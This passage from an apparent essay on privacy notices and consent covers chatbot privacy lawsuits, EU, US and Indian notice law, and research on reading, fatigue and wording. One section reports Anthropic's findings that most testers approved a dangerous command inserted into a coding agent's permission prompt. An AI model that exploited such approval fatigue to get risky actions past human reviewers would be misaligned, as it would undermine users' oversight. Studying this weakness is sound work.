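Broad wording can still be enough in the United States. In *Smith v. Facebook* (2018), people who had visited cancer websites sued over Facebook's collection of data about those visits. Facebook's policy disclosed that it collected information when people used other websites that carried its services, and that it used all its information about them to show relevant advertisements. The Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable person would understand this disclosure, although it did not mention cancer or health. In *Calhoun*, the court later distinguished *Smith* because Facebook had made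 no contrary promise, whereas Google had a specific notice that people could reasonably read as contradicting its general one.

American law is hardest on companies whose documents conflict. A developer with one broad policy may be safer than one that also has a help page promising more than the company delivers. This gives developers a bad incentive to avoid making specific promises.

### A ChatGPT user sues over her prompts

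Amargo Couture, a Californian, used ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 to ask about her health and finances. On 13 May 2026 she sued OpenAI in federal court in San Diego, alleging that tracking code from Meta and Google on ChatGPT's website sent those companies users' conversation topics, email addresses, and identifiers that can track people across sites. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's ChatGPT secretly sent your queries to Meta and Google, lawsuit claims*, she wants to represent everyone in the United States who has typed a query into the site.

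In July, OpenAI asked Judge Marilyn Huff to dismiss the case. It argued that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy when she created an account and entered her prompts. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI relied on wording that tells users their prompts go to vendors and service providers.

Couture rewrote her complaint before Huff ruled. In the new version, she quotes OpenAI's publicity, including a January report that called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" for 40 million people a day and another that said 200 million people a month asked it about money. On 19 August OpenAI asked Huff to dismiss this version too. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that the policy covers prompts on any subject, with no exception for health or budgeting.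 Huff had not then decided whether the case could continue, and Couture's allegations remained untested.

*Smith* helps OpenAI, because in that case too a general policy covered visits to websites about illness. The publicity is probably weaker evidence for Couture than the Chrome notice was for the plaintiffs in *Calhoun*, since calling a chatbot a healthcare ally is not a promise about who receives the data. Her better argument may be about the words "vendors and service providers". People would expect these to be firms that host a chatbot company's servers or process its payments. Fewer would think of Meta, which they know as the owner of Facebook and a seller of advertising. OpenAI's 2026 policy also mentions "marketing partners", which is closer to what she alleges, but the court would have to look at the wording in force when she typed her queries.

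Other American decisions in 2026 had different outcomes. In June a judge in San Francisco's federal district let a customer of the online pharmacy Express Scripts pursue a claim that Meta's tracking code collected health information without consent, as Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports. In September Meta defeated a suit over "voiceprints", the measurable features of a person's voice. The judge found that the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

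Users can also lose because they know too little about the data a company collected. In July, a judge dismissed a suit over Google's Gemini assistant, with permission to refile. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that this was partly because the plaintiffs had not been specific enough about which data Google accessed. A notice too vague to tell users what was collected may therefore protect the company at this stage of a case, even if it would fail as proof of consent later.

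Companies cannot rely on wording that people never see. In August a judge held that the sign-up and chat screens of xAI's chatbot Grok did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. xAI therefore could not use a clause in those terms to move a user's privacy suit to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

### India's notice on its own

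India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no equivalent of Europe's broad legitimate-interests ground, so companies there depend more on consent. Section 6 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, with a clear affirmative action, and limits it to the data the company needs for the stated purpose. In the Act's illustration, a woman installs a telemedicine app and agrees that it may use her data to provide medical advice and may read her phone contacts. Her consent covers only the use of her data for medical advice, because the app does not need her contacts for that.

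Under section 5, the company must give her a notice before or together with the request for consent. The government's November 2025 rules require this notice to make sense on its own, so a link to a privacy policy will not fill its gaps. The notice must use plain language to itemise the personal data, state the purpose, and describe the service or use that the data makes possible. It must also explain how to withdraw consent, exercise her rights and complain. Under the government's timetable, these notice duties take effect in May 2027, 18 months after the rules were published.

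Europe's authorities encourage companies to put detail on further pages, while India's rules call for everything essential in one place. But India's minimum contents are shorter, leaving out how long the company keeps the data and who else receives it, both of which Article 13 of the GDPR requires. An Indian notice could therefore be complete without mentioning that contractors read users' chats.

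The itemising rule suits a form with boxes for name and date of birth better than a chatbot, which accepts whatever people type. A notice that lists "your chats" is honest but hardly itemises anything, and it leaves out what the system infers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish seven states of information, including collected, inferred, generated and remembered, and argue that traditional data governance covers only collected information. India's notice rules seem open to the same criticism. The Act also excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, so these rules do little about training on public posts.

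### The four versions under three laws

The invented company's four notices would fare differently under different laws. The rough assessments below assume that the user saw each notice.

| Version | European Union | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chats and uploaded files train the models | Names the data and the purpose, but the user has not actively agreed | Probably covers training, but not people reading the chats | Names the data loosely and the purpose clearly, but gives no way to withdraw |
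| 2: on by default, can be switched off, no advertising | The default rules out consent, though the switch can serve as a way to object | The choice helps the company, and the advertising promise can be used against it | The default fails the test of affirmative action |
| 3: staff and contractors read some chats, kept three years | Adds recipients and a time limit, which the law requires | Probably covers reading by contractors | Goes beyond the minimum contents |
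| 4: training is irreversible, leak test, new request for new purposes, auditor | Spells out the consequences of a complex use | Makes it harder for users to say that a leak surprised them | The promise to ask again largely repeats the law |

Version 1 gains the most in the United States because it names the practice. Version 2 then creates a new risk for the company. If tracking code on its website sent chat topics to an advertising firm, users could quote "We do not use your chats for advertising" in court, as the Chrome users quoted Google's notice.

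In September 2026, two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI over the practice that Version 3 describes. They allege that "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, as Law360 reports in *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Version 3 would have been useful then, but a European regulator might still object to its phrase "some of these chats" and ask why the company could not give a number.

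In Europe and India, a setting that is on by default does not count as consent, however clearly the company describes it. In Europe, the company could rely on legitimate interests instead, and version 4 would then be a fairly good notice once it named the company, the interest and the user's other rights, including the right to complain to an authority. In India, the company would need to turn training off by default and ask users for consent.

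Training on the tax letter may require more than that, even in Europe. If the letter mentions a disability allowance, it contains health data, and the company needs the user's explicit consent to train on it unless an exception applies. None of the four versions includes a request for explicit consent.

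## How much of a notice people read and understand

The Ninth Circuit, ruling on Google's Chrome browser, asked what a reasonable person would have understood after reading all of the company's disclosures together. Few users read even one. Researchers have calculated how long it would take to read them all and recorded what people do instead.

### What it would cost to read everything

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, imagined an American who reads the privacy policy of every website she visits, once a year. The time she needs is:

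sites visited in a year × words in a policy ÷ words read per minute

"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimates that a person would need 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, to read the privacy policy of every site they visit. The estimate assumes 1,462 sites a year, 2,514 words per policy and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is typical of someone with a high school education. At that speed, each policy takes about ten minutes. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, apparently by mistake, since the inputs produce 244.) The paper values an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage and an hour at work at twice the wage, so the reading time is worth $3,534 a year per person and $781 billion for the whole country. American online advertising brought in about $21 billion a year.

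The number of sites is the weakest input. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, had counted the sites people visited in a month, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied by twelve, then subtracted about a quarter for home use and a third for work because people return to the same sites. They based those reductions on a comparison of weekly and monthly figures, and they acknowledge that the pattern may not hold over a year. If people visit fewer new sites as the months go by, the estimate of 1,462 sites a year is too high.

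The two researchers also tested skimming, since hardly anyone reads a policy word for word. They gave 212 people one of six policies and asked five questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on a marketing list. With policies of about 2,500 words, the median person took 23 to 24 minutes, more than twice as long as reading the whole text should take. This suggests that finding answers in a policy can take longer than reading it. The researchers estimated that skimming would take 154 hours a year, but they based this only on the warm-up question, which asked for the company's street address and took about six minutes.

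Policies have grown since then. Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, analysed 56,416 policies and found that their average length had roughly doubled in ten years and quadrupled since 2000, with significant increases after Europe and California passed new privacy laws. NordVPN's *Nine and a half hours to read the privacy policies* reports that the average Australian policy is 6,876 words long and that reading the policies of the 96 sites a person visits in a month would take 46 hours. Applying McDonald and Cranor's reduction for home use gives about 410 hours a year. NordVPN sells privacy software and has an interest in a high estimate, but the Australian consumer group CHOICE found even longer policies. In its *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?*, the policies that participants came across in 24 hours averaged 13,323 words, though Microsoft's, at more than 90,000,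 must have pulled up the average.

Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, quotes Cranor as saying, "I do not spend 244 hours per year reading privacy policies."

### The same calculation for AI services

Someone who uses a few AI services has far less to read. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected every version they could find of AI developers' privacy policies up to August 2025. The word counts below are their averages over all versions, and the reading times assume 250 words a minute.

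| Developer | Average words | Minutes to read once | Versions found | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,797 | 11 | 22 | Feb 2021 – Jun 2025 |
| Anthropic | 3,768 | 15 | 13 | Feb 2023 – May 2025 |
| xAI | 5,646 | 23 | 9 | Nov 2023 – Jul 2025 |
| Mistral | 2,462 | 10 | 12 | Sep 2023 – May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 3,625 | 15 | 7 | Nov 2023 – Jul 2025 |

A person who uses ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would need about 49 minutes to read the three policies once, and someone who uses all five developers' services would need 73 minutes. Today's versions probably take longer than these averages. In September, Cawley (2026) reported a reading time of more than 20 minutes in *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*. If that applies to each policy, reading three would take more than an hour.

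OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also each revised their policies about five times a year, so rereading all three each time would take about four hours a year at the older lengths. Users probably don't read the updates either, according to *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026). Reading the contracts and supporting documents would take more time. OpenAI's American terms add about 12 minutes, and Tao and colleagues counted 27 supporting documents for Anthropic alone, 24 of them help articles.

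Four hours a year is less than two per cent of McDonald and Cranor's total. Their argument that nobody has time to read everything is strong for the web as a whole but much weaker for the two or three services a person tells about her tax and health problems. If people skip those notices too, lack of time cannot be the whole reason.

### What people do with the document in front of them

Some economists have argued that only a few customers need to read the small print, because sellers can't tell careful buyers from careless ones and so have to offer everyone terms that the careful ones will accept. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tested this idea, known as the informed-minority hypothesis, in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014). They tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and checked who opened the licence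 agreement.

Only one or two in every thousand software shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part. Even if bad terms drove away every one of these readers, a company would lose at most 0.2% of its shoppers, which is hardly enough to make it change the terms. The evidence is strong because it comes from observing real shoppers rather than surveying them. But these shoppers were buying software, and someone buying a photo editor has less reason to worry than someone typing her symptoms into a chatbot.

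In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and allowed the network to pass their data to employers and the US National Security Agency. About three quarters of the students chose a quick sign-up option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. All the students had to go through the terms of service, where they spent an average of 51 seconds.

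*Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them*, by the law firm Linklaters, puts proper reading times at about 30 minutes for the policy and 15 for the terms. It also notes that a British judgment about the credit agency Experian referred to this research. At 250 words a minute, a student reading steadily for 51 seconds would get through about 210 words. Even so, 97% accepted the policy and 93% the terms. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch concluded that 98% had missed the absurd clauses.

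That last figure is the least secure, because the researchers relied on the concerns that students raised afterwards, and a student might have seen the clause about the child and taken it for a joke. The students also had little to lose by joining a network they had never heard of at their university's invitation. But the reading times do not depend on what anyone remembered or mentioned. If consent requires a person to know what she is permitting, as Millum and Bromwich hold, most of these students consented to very little of what was in the documents.

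### Careful readers disagree about the meaning

Even if everyone had read the whole text, some people would still not have understood it. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues gave the same privacy policies from shops and from news and entertainment companies to privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and online crowd workers, who stood in for ordinary internet users. Everyone answered nine basic questions about what data the companies collected, how they used it and how long they kept it.

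Experts, students and ordinary users largely agreed on what the policies said about some kinds of data collection and deletion. They disagreed most about whether and how a company shared data with others. Students and ordinary users often read these passages differently from the experts, who also disagreed among themselves. Reidenberg and colleagues blame ambiguous wording and suggest that such policies could legally count as unfair and deceptive.

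This finding matters more for developers than the reading-time estimates do, because a company can write a sentence that two experts will read the same way, but it can't make its users patient. Amargo Couture's lawsuit against OpenAI is also about data sharing. If privacy experts can't agree on what such passages allow, it is hard to say that a user who accepted "vendors and service providers" had agreed to any particular list of companies.

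### Notice fatigue

Notice fatigue is the habit of accepting notices without reading them, and it grows with the number and length of the notices. For example, a person opens a news article and a box covers it, asking her to accept tracking. If she accepts, she can read the article straight away, while declining may take her through a second page of settings. She sees no harm from accepting, because if an advertising firm later buys a profile of her, she will never connect it with that click. After a few hundred similar boxes on other sites, she recognises the box by its shape and clicks "accept" before reading it.

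Skipping consent notices is partly sensible when nearly all of them are harmless and declining rarely changes much. But people who skip them can miss one that matters if it looks like the others. Some people also read nothing because they feel powerless to act on what they would learn, which privacy researchers call digital resignation. Tao and colleagues describe it as common among people who say they worry about privacy.

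In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed that people accept consent requests out of habit. Their field experiment randomly varied the design of a consent request shown to more than 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept when the request resembled the licence agreements that appear during software installation, and more than half decided within eight seconds. Because these users had sought out a privacy tool, the general public is unlikely to be more careful.

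Consent banners have since made such requests routine. Wagner cites research finding that 62% of European websites displayed a cookie notice after the GDPR took effect. In 2019, Christine Utz and colleagues tested different banners on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Visitors accepted tracking more often when the banner offered a single yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category or company separately. In a 2020 experiment with only 40 people, Midas Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The data use was the same either way. People seem to choose whatever closes a banner fastest, so their clicks are poor evidence of what they want. Neither experiment shows that this habit grows stronger with each banner.

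Browser warnings are more encouraging. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million of them in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). People ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's security certificate, the file that proves a website is what it claims to be. They ignored only about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malicious software and fake login pages, and about a tenth of the same kinds of warning in Firefox. Certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites whose owners had made a mistake, so users had some reason to distrust them. People still pay attention to warnings that are usually right, so a developer that warns about everything loses their attention.

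### Agents that ask before each step

Programmers who use AI agents now face this problem daily. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer, and for a long time asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic warned in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* of "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Other writers cite that post for an approval rate of 93%. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

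The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether users read permission prompts, because most commands are routine and approving them is correct. Comparing it with how users respond to plans in the same product is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. A plan usually comes before the work starts, it is in ordinary language, and rejecting it gets the user a better one. Permission prompts interrupt the work dozens or hundreds of times a day, and rejecting one mostly causes delay.

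Anthropic also tested whether people notice when they should refuse a permission request. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. About 86% of testers approved it, and 143 refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

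These figures fit the fatigue explanation well, with some reservations. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop may be due to a larger share of fast clickers among those still clicking by then. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad.

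Many users had stopped approving commands one at a time. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used the setting that turns the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts already off. Those users had given one broad consent instead of approving each command.

A permission prompt is about as specific as a disclosure can be, and far more specific than any privacy notice, because it shows the exact command while the user can still stop it. Yet most testers approved a command that could have done serious damage. A rule that makes companies ask separately about each use of data, as European regulators require for consent, will therefore work better if the company has few uses to ask about. If it has fifty, people may give the last request no more attention than the testers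 gave their last prompt.

### Readers who are not users

Defenders of privacy notices can reply that people other than customers do most of the useful reading. In the United States, companies at first published privacy policies voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, treated breaking a promise in one as a deceptive practice. The FTC could enforce a promise even if customers hadn't read it.

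The FTC once acted against a company that had no privacy policy of its own. McDonald and Cranor describe how Cartmanager supplied shopping-cart software to online shops and secretly rented out lists of their customers, although the shops had told customers that they would not sell their data. The FTC argued that Cartmanager had acted unfairly by violating its clients' policies. A developer whose chatbot runs inside a bank's app could be in a similar position if it used customers' chats in a way that the bank's notice ruled out.

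Researchers also read notices that users ignore. Tao and colleagues compared successive versions of AI developers' policies, as no ordinary user would, and identified 3,463 sentence-level changes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) bases recommendations to policymakers on developers' policies, while accepting that consumers rarely read them. Instead of reading 13 policies, anyone choosing a chatbot can consult Incogni's *Gen AI and LLM Data Privacy Ranking 2026* (2026), which scores 13 services on 11 criteria. Incogni sells a service that removes people's data from the internet, so it benefits when readers worry about their privacy.

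These readers can handle long documents much better than users can, but they cannot resolve vague wording either. Incogni's researchers could not tell from phrases like "publicly available information" which data had gone into any company's models. They also seem to have had trouble with Anthropic's documents. Their ranking reports that since a July 2026 update Anthropic trains on conversations unless the user opts out, but its summary of the company still describes training as opt-in. Most people who rely on the ranking would not notice the conflict.

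Outside readers can protect users, but they can't consent for them. A journalist who exposes a bad clause helps everyone who accepted it, but her reading it doesn't make their consent any more informed. She also can't show that a company's statement is false unless it is specific enough to check. In one study that Wagner cites, 40% of the mobile apps examined behaved in ways that did not match their privacy policies. Researchers can make that comparison when a policy names the data and the recipient, but they have much less to compare when it refers only to "improving our services".

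## What more specific wording does to people's decisions

People who read and understand a whole notice may still make the choice they would have made without it. Researchers have tested whether more specific wording changes what people agree to, and the results of three experiments seem to conflict. Patients in New York were much less willing to let an AI system record their appointments after hearing more about it. Americans who read explicit privacy clauses and those who read vague ones thought they had given companies the same permission. In a game with cash prizes, people judged privacy policies more accurately when the policies were short and to the point.

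### Patients who learned where the recording goes

AI scribes record medical consultations and draft the doctor's notes from the recording. NYU Langone Health, a large hospital system in New York, piloted them in its clinics and had clinicians ask each patient aloud for permission at the start of the visit. American informed-consent law probably doesn't require doctors to ask, since taking notes is not a treatment.

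In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 NYU Langone patients who had already encountered an AI scribe at an appointment. After a brief description of the scribe, 84 patients (81.6%) consented. Only 57 (55.3%) consented after a longer description that added details about the AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies.

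Patients can learn very little from a brief description. The *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement*, which the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine offers its own clinics, begins with the doctor mentioning "an approved AI scribe to help create a draft note from our visit" and adding that it lets her concentrate on the conversation. This is not the wording the New York patients judged. A patient who agreed after hearing only those two sentences would not know which company made the tool or what happened to the recording. The school does advise doctors to adapt the script to the way their scribe handles audio.

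The New York figures come from a survey, not from decisions made in a clinic. Both percentages are out of all 103 patients, so the same people apparently judged both descriptions, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected their second answer to differ. Most of the patients had a college education, and all spoke English. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause.

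In real appointments hardly anyone refuses. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients declined after signs or a spoken explanation informed them about the scribe. The setting may explain part of the difference. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" asked one of the New York doctors. Survey respondents didn't face that pressure, so their answers may come closer to what patients want. Refusing also had no drawback for them, because they didn't then have to watch their doctor type.

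### Explicit and vague clauses

In two experiments, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, varied the legal wording while keeping the company's practice the same. They showed large samples of Americans, weighted to match the census, short excerpts from Facebook, Google and Yahoo privacy policies at issue in lawsuits, and randomly assigned each person a vague or an explicit version. University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes a sample of 1,441 social media and email users, who read about Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of emails, the practice at issue in the Gmail case.

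The researchers asked whether agreeing to the policy would permit the company to engage in these practices. Participants generally said yes, and explicit wording made no measurable difference, even though many had read the excerpts closely. Judges had already ruled that some of the vague excerpts did not give users enough notice. Participants also considered the practices intrusive, so indifference does not explain their answers.

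Strahilevitz's explanation is that lawyers concentrate on the words of a policy, while other people draw on their experience and beliefs. For example, someone who has noticed advertisements that match her emails may assume that Google scans them and that its lawyers have made this legal. The clause then adds little to what she already believes, whichever version she reads.

This experiment measured what people thought they had permitted, not whether they would sign up, so explicit wording might still drive some customers away.

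The finding poses a problem for American courts, which ask what a reasonable user would understand. If judges answered that question with a survey, they would often uphold vague clauses. The reasoning would also be circular, because as companies became more invasive, people would expect more invasive practices and vague clauses would permit them. Kar and Yu (2025), in *The Contractual Death and Rebirth of Privacy*, propose that courts instead use shared meaning analysis, which separates policy text that adds enforceable terms to a contract from boilerplate that does not. Under this method, a user's resignation would be weaker evidence that she had agreed to anything.

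Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton found even less effect when they changed how a policy looked and read. In a fake survey about treatments for sexually transmitted diseases, they asked people intimate questions. Each person saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one that followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles and concrete examples, to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen. The recommended practices did not change people's understanding of their rights or their willingness to answer.

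According to Chilton, the clearest version told people that the researchers would sell their data and give it to insurance companies, yet those people were still "very pleased" with the policy, as was the group that saw the blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that such disclosures fail, and because readers might suspect bias, he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data.

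### A score for how well a notice works

None of these studies can show whether people chose well, because nobody knows which patients should have refused the scribe. In *Cognitive Economic Curves*, Bucher, Caplin and colleagues (2025) solved this by paying people according to a rule, so that every choice had a right answer.

Three hundred people recruited online each judged 36 privacy policies for fictional apps. For each policy, the screen listed five features to avoid, called red flags, such as location tracking. A participant started every round with 50 coins. If she accepted an app with two red flags or fewer, she gained 0, 5 or 50 coins, depending on the round's stake. If she accepted one with three or more, she lost the same number. If she rejected the app, she kept her 50. At the end, the computer picked one round at random, and each coin she held in that round gave her a 1% chance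 of winning $8.

In one sample policy, the app tracks location, collects device information and has weak security, but it doesn't use cookies or build user profiles. Three of the five red flags are present, so the user should reject it.

The researchers varied how wordy the policies were. A succinct policy had sentences like "We use your device's GPS or other location services to track your whereabouts." A wordy one used three sentences and 42 words to convey the same fact, beginning with the statement that the company "systematically collects and processes location data". The researchers also added ten irrelevant features to some policies, while others covered only the five that mattered.

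Bucher and colleagues plot the share of people who accept each kind of policy against what accepting it would gain or lose them, and call the result a cognitive economic curve. With a perfectly clear notice, everybody accepts the good policies and nobody accepts the bad ones, so the curve is as steep as possible. With an incomprehensible notice, people accept good and bad policies equally often, so the curve is flat. Real notices fall in between, and people usually make fewer mistakes when more money is at stake.

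The curve produces a comprehensibility score. In this experiment, where a policy had an even chance of being good, the formula simplifies to:

score = 2 × (average accuracy − 50%)

Accuracy is the share of correct choices, averaged over every stake from 0 to 50 coins. The score rescales accuracy so that guessing gets 0% and perfect choices get 100%. If people judge one notice correctly 80% of the time at every stake, its score is 2 × (80% − 50%) = 60%. Suppose that with a second notice, accuracy rises steadily from 60% when nothing is at stake to 80% at 50 coins. The average is 70%, so the score is 40%. Both notices lead to the same accuracy at 50 coins, but the second scores lower because it takes more effort to understand. This interpretation assumes that people put in extra effort only when the stake makes it worthwhile.

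People chose best with succinct policies that contained nothing irrelevant, and worst with wordy policies that included irrelevant features. Irrelevant features worsened choices more than wordiness did. People spent longer on succinct policies with ten extra features than on wordy policies without them, and still made more mistakes. The Flesch score, a common readability formula, does not capture the effect of irrelevant features because it measures only word and sentence length.

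Irrelevant detail made people reject more good policies, and wordiness made them accept more bad ones. Neither increased the other kind of mistake. Bucher and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail makes a policy's good features harder to notice, while wordiness obscures its bad ones. Higher stakes reduced wrongful rejections much more than wrongful acceptances. A company that wants as many customers as possible therefore has a reason to cut irrelevant facts from its notice, but much less reason to rewrite its bad news in plain English.

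Even the highest stake was worth only about 11 cents a round, and participants had to scroll to the end of each policy, which few people would do at home. The researchers had also told them exactly what to look for.

### Why a new fact can matter more than a sharper phrase

The experiments changed different things, and they asked people to decide different things.

| Experiment | What differed between the versions | What people decided | Result |
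|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | Facts about storage, AI features and companies | Whether to allow a recording | Consent fell from 81.6% to 55.3% |
| Strahilevitz and Kugler | How explicitly the policy described a practice | What agreeing would permit | No measurable difference |
| Bucher and colleagues | How easily people could find the relevant facts | Whether to accept an app | Better choices with short, focused policies |

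The most likely explanation for these different results is that specific wording changes a decision when it tells readers something that matters to them and that they didn't already know. Many patients probably had not considered that a company might keep a recording of their appointment. Google's users already believed that it analysed their emails, so an explicit clause only confirmed this. In the game with cash prizes, every version contained the relevant facts, but the versions differed in how much work it took to find them.

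Ben-Shahar and Chilton's result fits less neatly, since the sale of intimate answers to insurers should have been new information to anyone. People may not have read the policy, or they may have doubted that a medical survey would sell their answers. A new fact can change people's decisions only if it reaches them and they believe it. People are more likely to hear and believe it if a doctor mentions it aloud.

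If this explanation is right, the invented chatbot company's first rewrite, "We use your chats and the files you upload to train our AI models", may change few decisions, because many users already assume that chatbots learn from their chats. Learning that contractors read some of the chats would probably change more. But these experiments differed in their participants and settings as well as their wording, so a proper test would have to vary new facts and legal precision separately in the same group of people.

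On Millum and Bromwich's view, the company would owe users the more specific wording even if it changed nobody's decision. Outsiders could also check that wording more easily.

### Scoring vague words

Bucher and colleagues score a notice by how people behave after reading it. Scoring the words themselves takes less work. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (2016), Jaspreet Bhatia, Travis Breaux, Joel Reidenberg and Thomas Norton sorted the vague terms in 15 privacy policies into four groups: open conditions ("as needed"), generalisations ("typically"), possibilities ("may") and indefinite quantities ("certain").

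The researchers then showed people pairs of sentences that differed only in these terms and asked which was vaguer. They turned the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. If two sentences have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that a reader picks the first as vaguer is:

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

To take invented numbers, if a sentence with "may" scores 1 for vagueness and the same sentence with "may, as needed" scores 3, readers should pick the second as vaguer three times out of four. In a separate experiment with imagined scenarios, people became less willing to share personal information as the wording became vaguer. Detail put people off in the New York survey, but it included facts that many patients disliked. An exact statement of a harmless practice might well reassure people.

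In a related paper, *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) used software to score sets of policies and find out whether disclosures the government requires are less ambiguous than those companies write voluntarily. A regulator could use such scores to pick out the most ambiguous policies for closer reading.

Lists of vague words can miss serious vagueness, however. A score based on terms such as "may", "certain" and "as needed" would rate "We use your content to improve our services" as precise, because the sentence contains none of them. It is vague because the ordinary words "content", "improve" and "services" could cover so much. A company could remove every hedge from its notice and get an excellent score without telling users anything more.

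Another measure is whether careful readers agree on what a clause means. Privacy experts often disagree. Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?* presents an article by the law professor Chris Bradley about experts whom courts appoint when a company wants to sell its customers' data, for example in a liquidation. These experts also interpreted even common clauses inconsistently. Asking several people what a sentence permits and counting their answers would catch "improve our services", which a word list would miss.

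### Can a notice be both simple and complete?

Nissenbaum's transparency paradox is that a full notice is too long to understand, while a short one leaves out what matters. The problem gets worse when companies combine data from many sources. In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), she and Solon Barocas point out that nobody can predict, when the data is collected, what conclusions these companies will draw from it, so even a very long notice could not list them all.

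They add that one person's refusal may achieve little when a company can judge her from other people's data, as with the lending model. The two therefore want consent to operate alongside baseline duties that companies must meet whatever users click.

Some evidence supports longer, more detailed notices. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*, an online study of 749 people, found that readers finished layered notices, which put a short summary in front of the full text, faster than ordinary policies but understood them less accurately. *In Defense of the Long Privacy Statement*, by the legal scholar Mike Hintze, argues that no short format has proved a satisfactory substitute for a full description.

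Bucher and colleagues' results appear to show the opposite, since people chose better when irrelevant material was removed. But their succinct policies could be both simple and complete only because the researchers had decided in advance which five features mattered. In a sample policy, one of the sentences the researchers counted as irrelevant discloses that the company uses people's data to train artificial intelligence, which could be the most important sentence in the policy for someone typing her symptoms into a chatbot.

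The paradox is therefore strongest when readers care about different things. A notice can be short and complete for one person, but one that covers everyone's concerns makes each reader search through other people's. For some decisions, most readers have the same concerns. Of the 103 patients in New York, 99 considered it important to know how the audio would be used, 99 wanted to know where it would go and 101 wanted to know who could access it. A hospital could answer all three questions in a few sentences, so the paradox has much less force here.

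### Alarm or better judgement

Hospitals and developers could object that consent fell in New York because the longer description frightened people rather than because it helped them decide. One of the New York doctors said that some patients respond to the request with "Why do you have to ask me about this?" and that "the asking in itself causes suspicion".

*Now that you mention it* (Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence for this objection. In an online experiment, 475 people read a newspaper extract and then answered personal questions. Some read reassuring news about Dropbox and Microsoft adopting a standard that protects users' data, some read that Facebook was making money from its users' data, and the rest read about the health benefits of wearable devices, with no mention of privacy.

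| News extract | Gave first name | Gave email address |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring about privacy | 45% | 31% |
| Worrying about privacy | 47% | 33% |
| Not about privacy | 59% | 47% |

The good news made people as cautious as the bad news did. In an earlier experiment with 600 people, reassuring, worrying and neutral texts, all taken from privacy policies, had much the same effect. Marreiros and colleagues conclude that privacy concerns lie dormant until something brings them to mind. Merely mentioning storage and companies may therefore have caused some of the fall in New York. A longer description could also mislead patients by including irrelevant detail, which Bucher and colleagues found makes people reject good offers.

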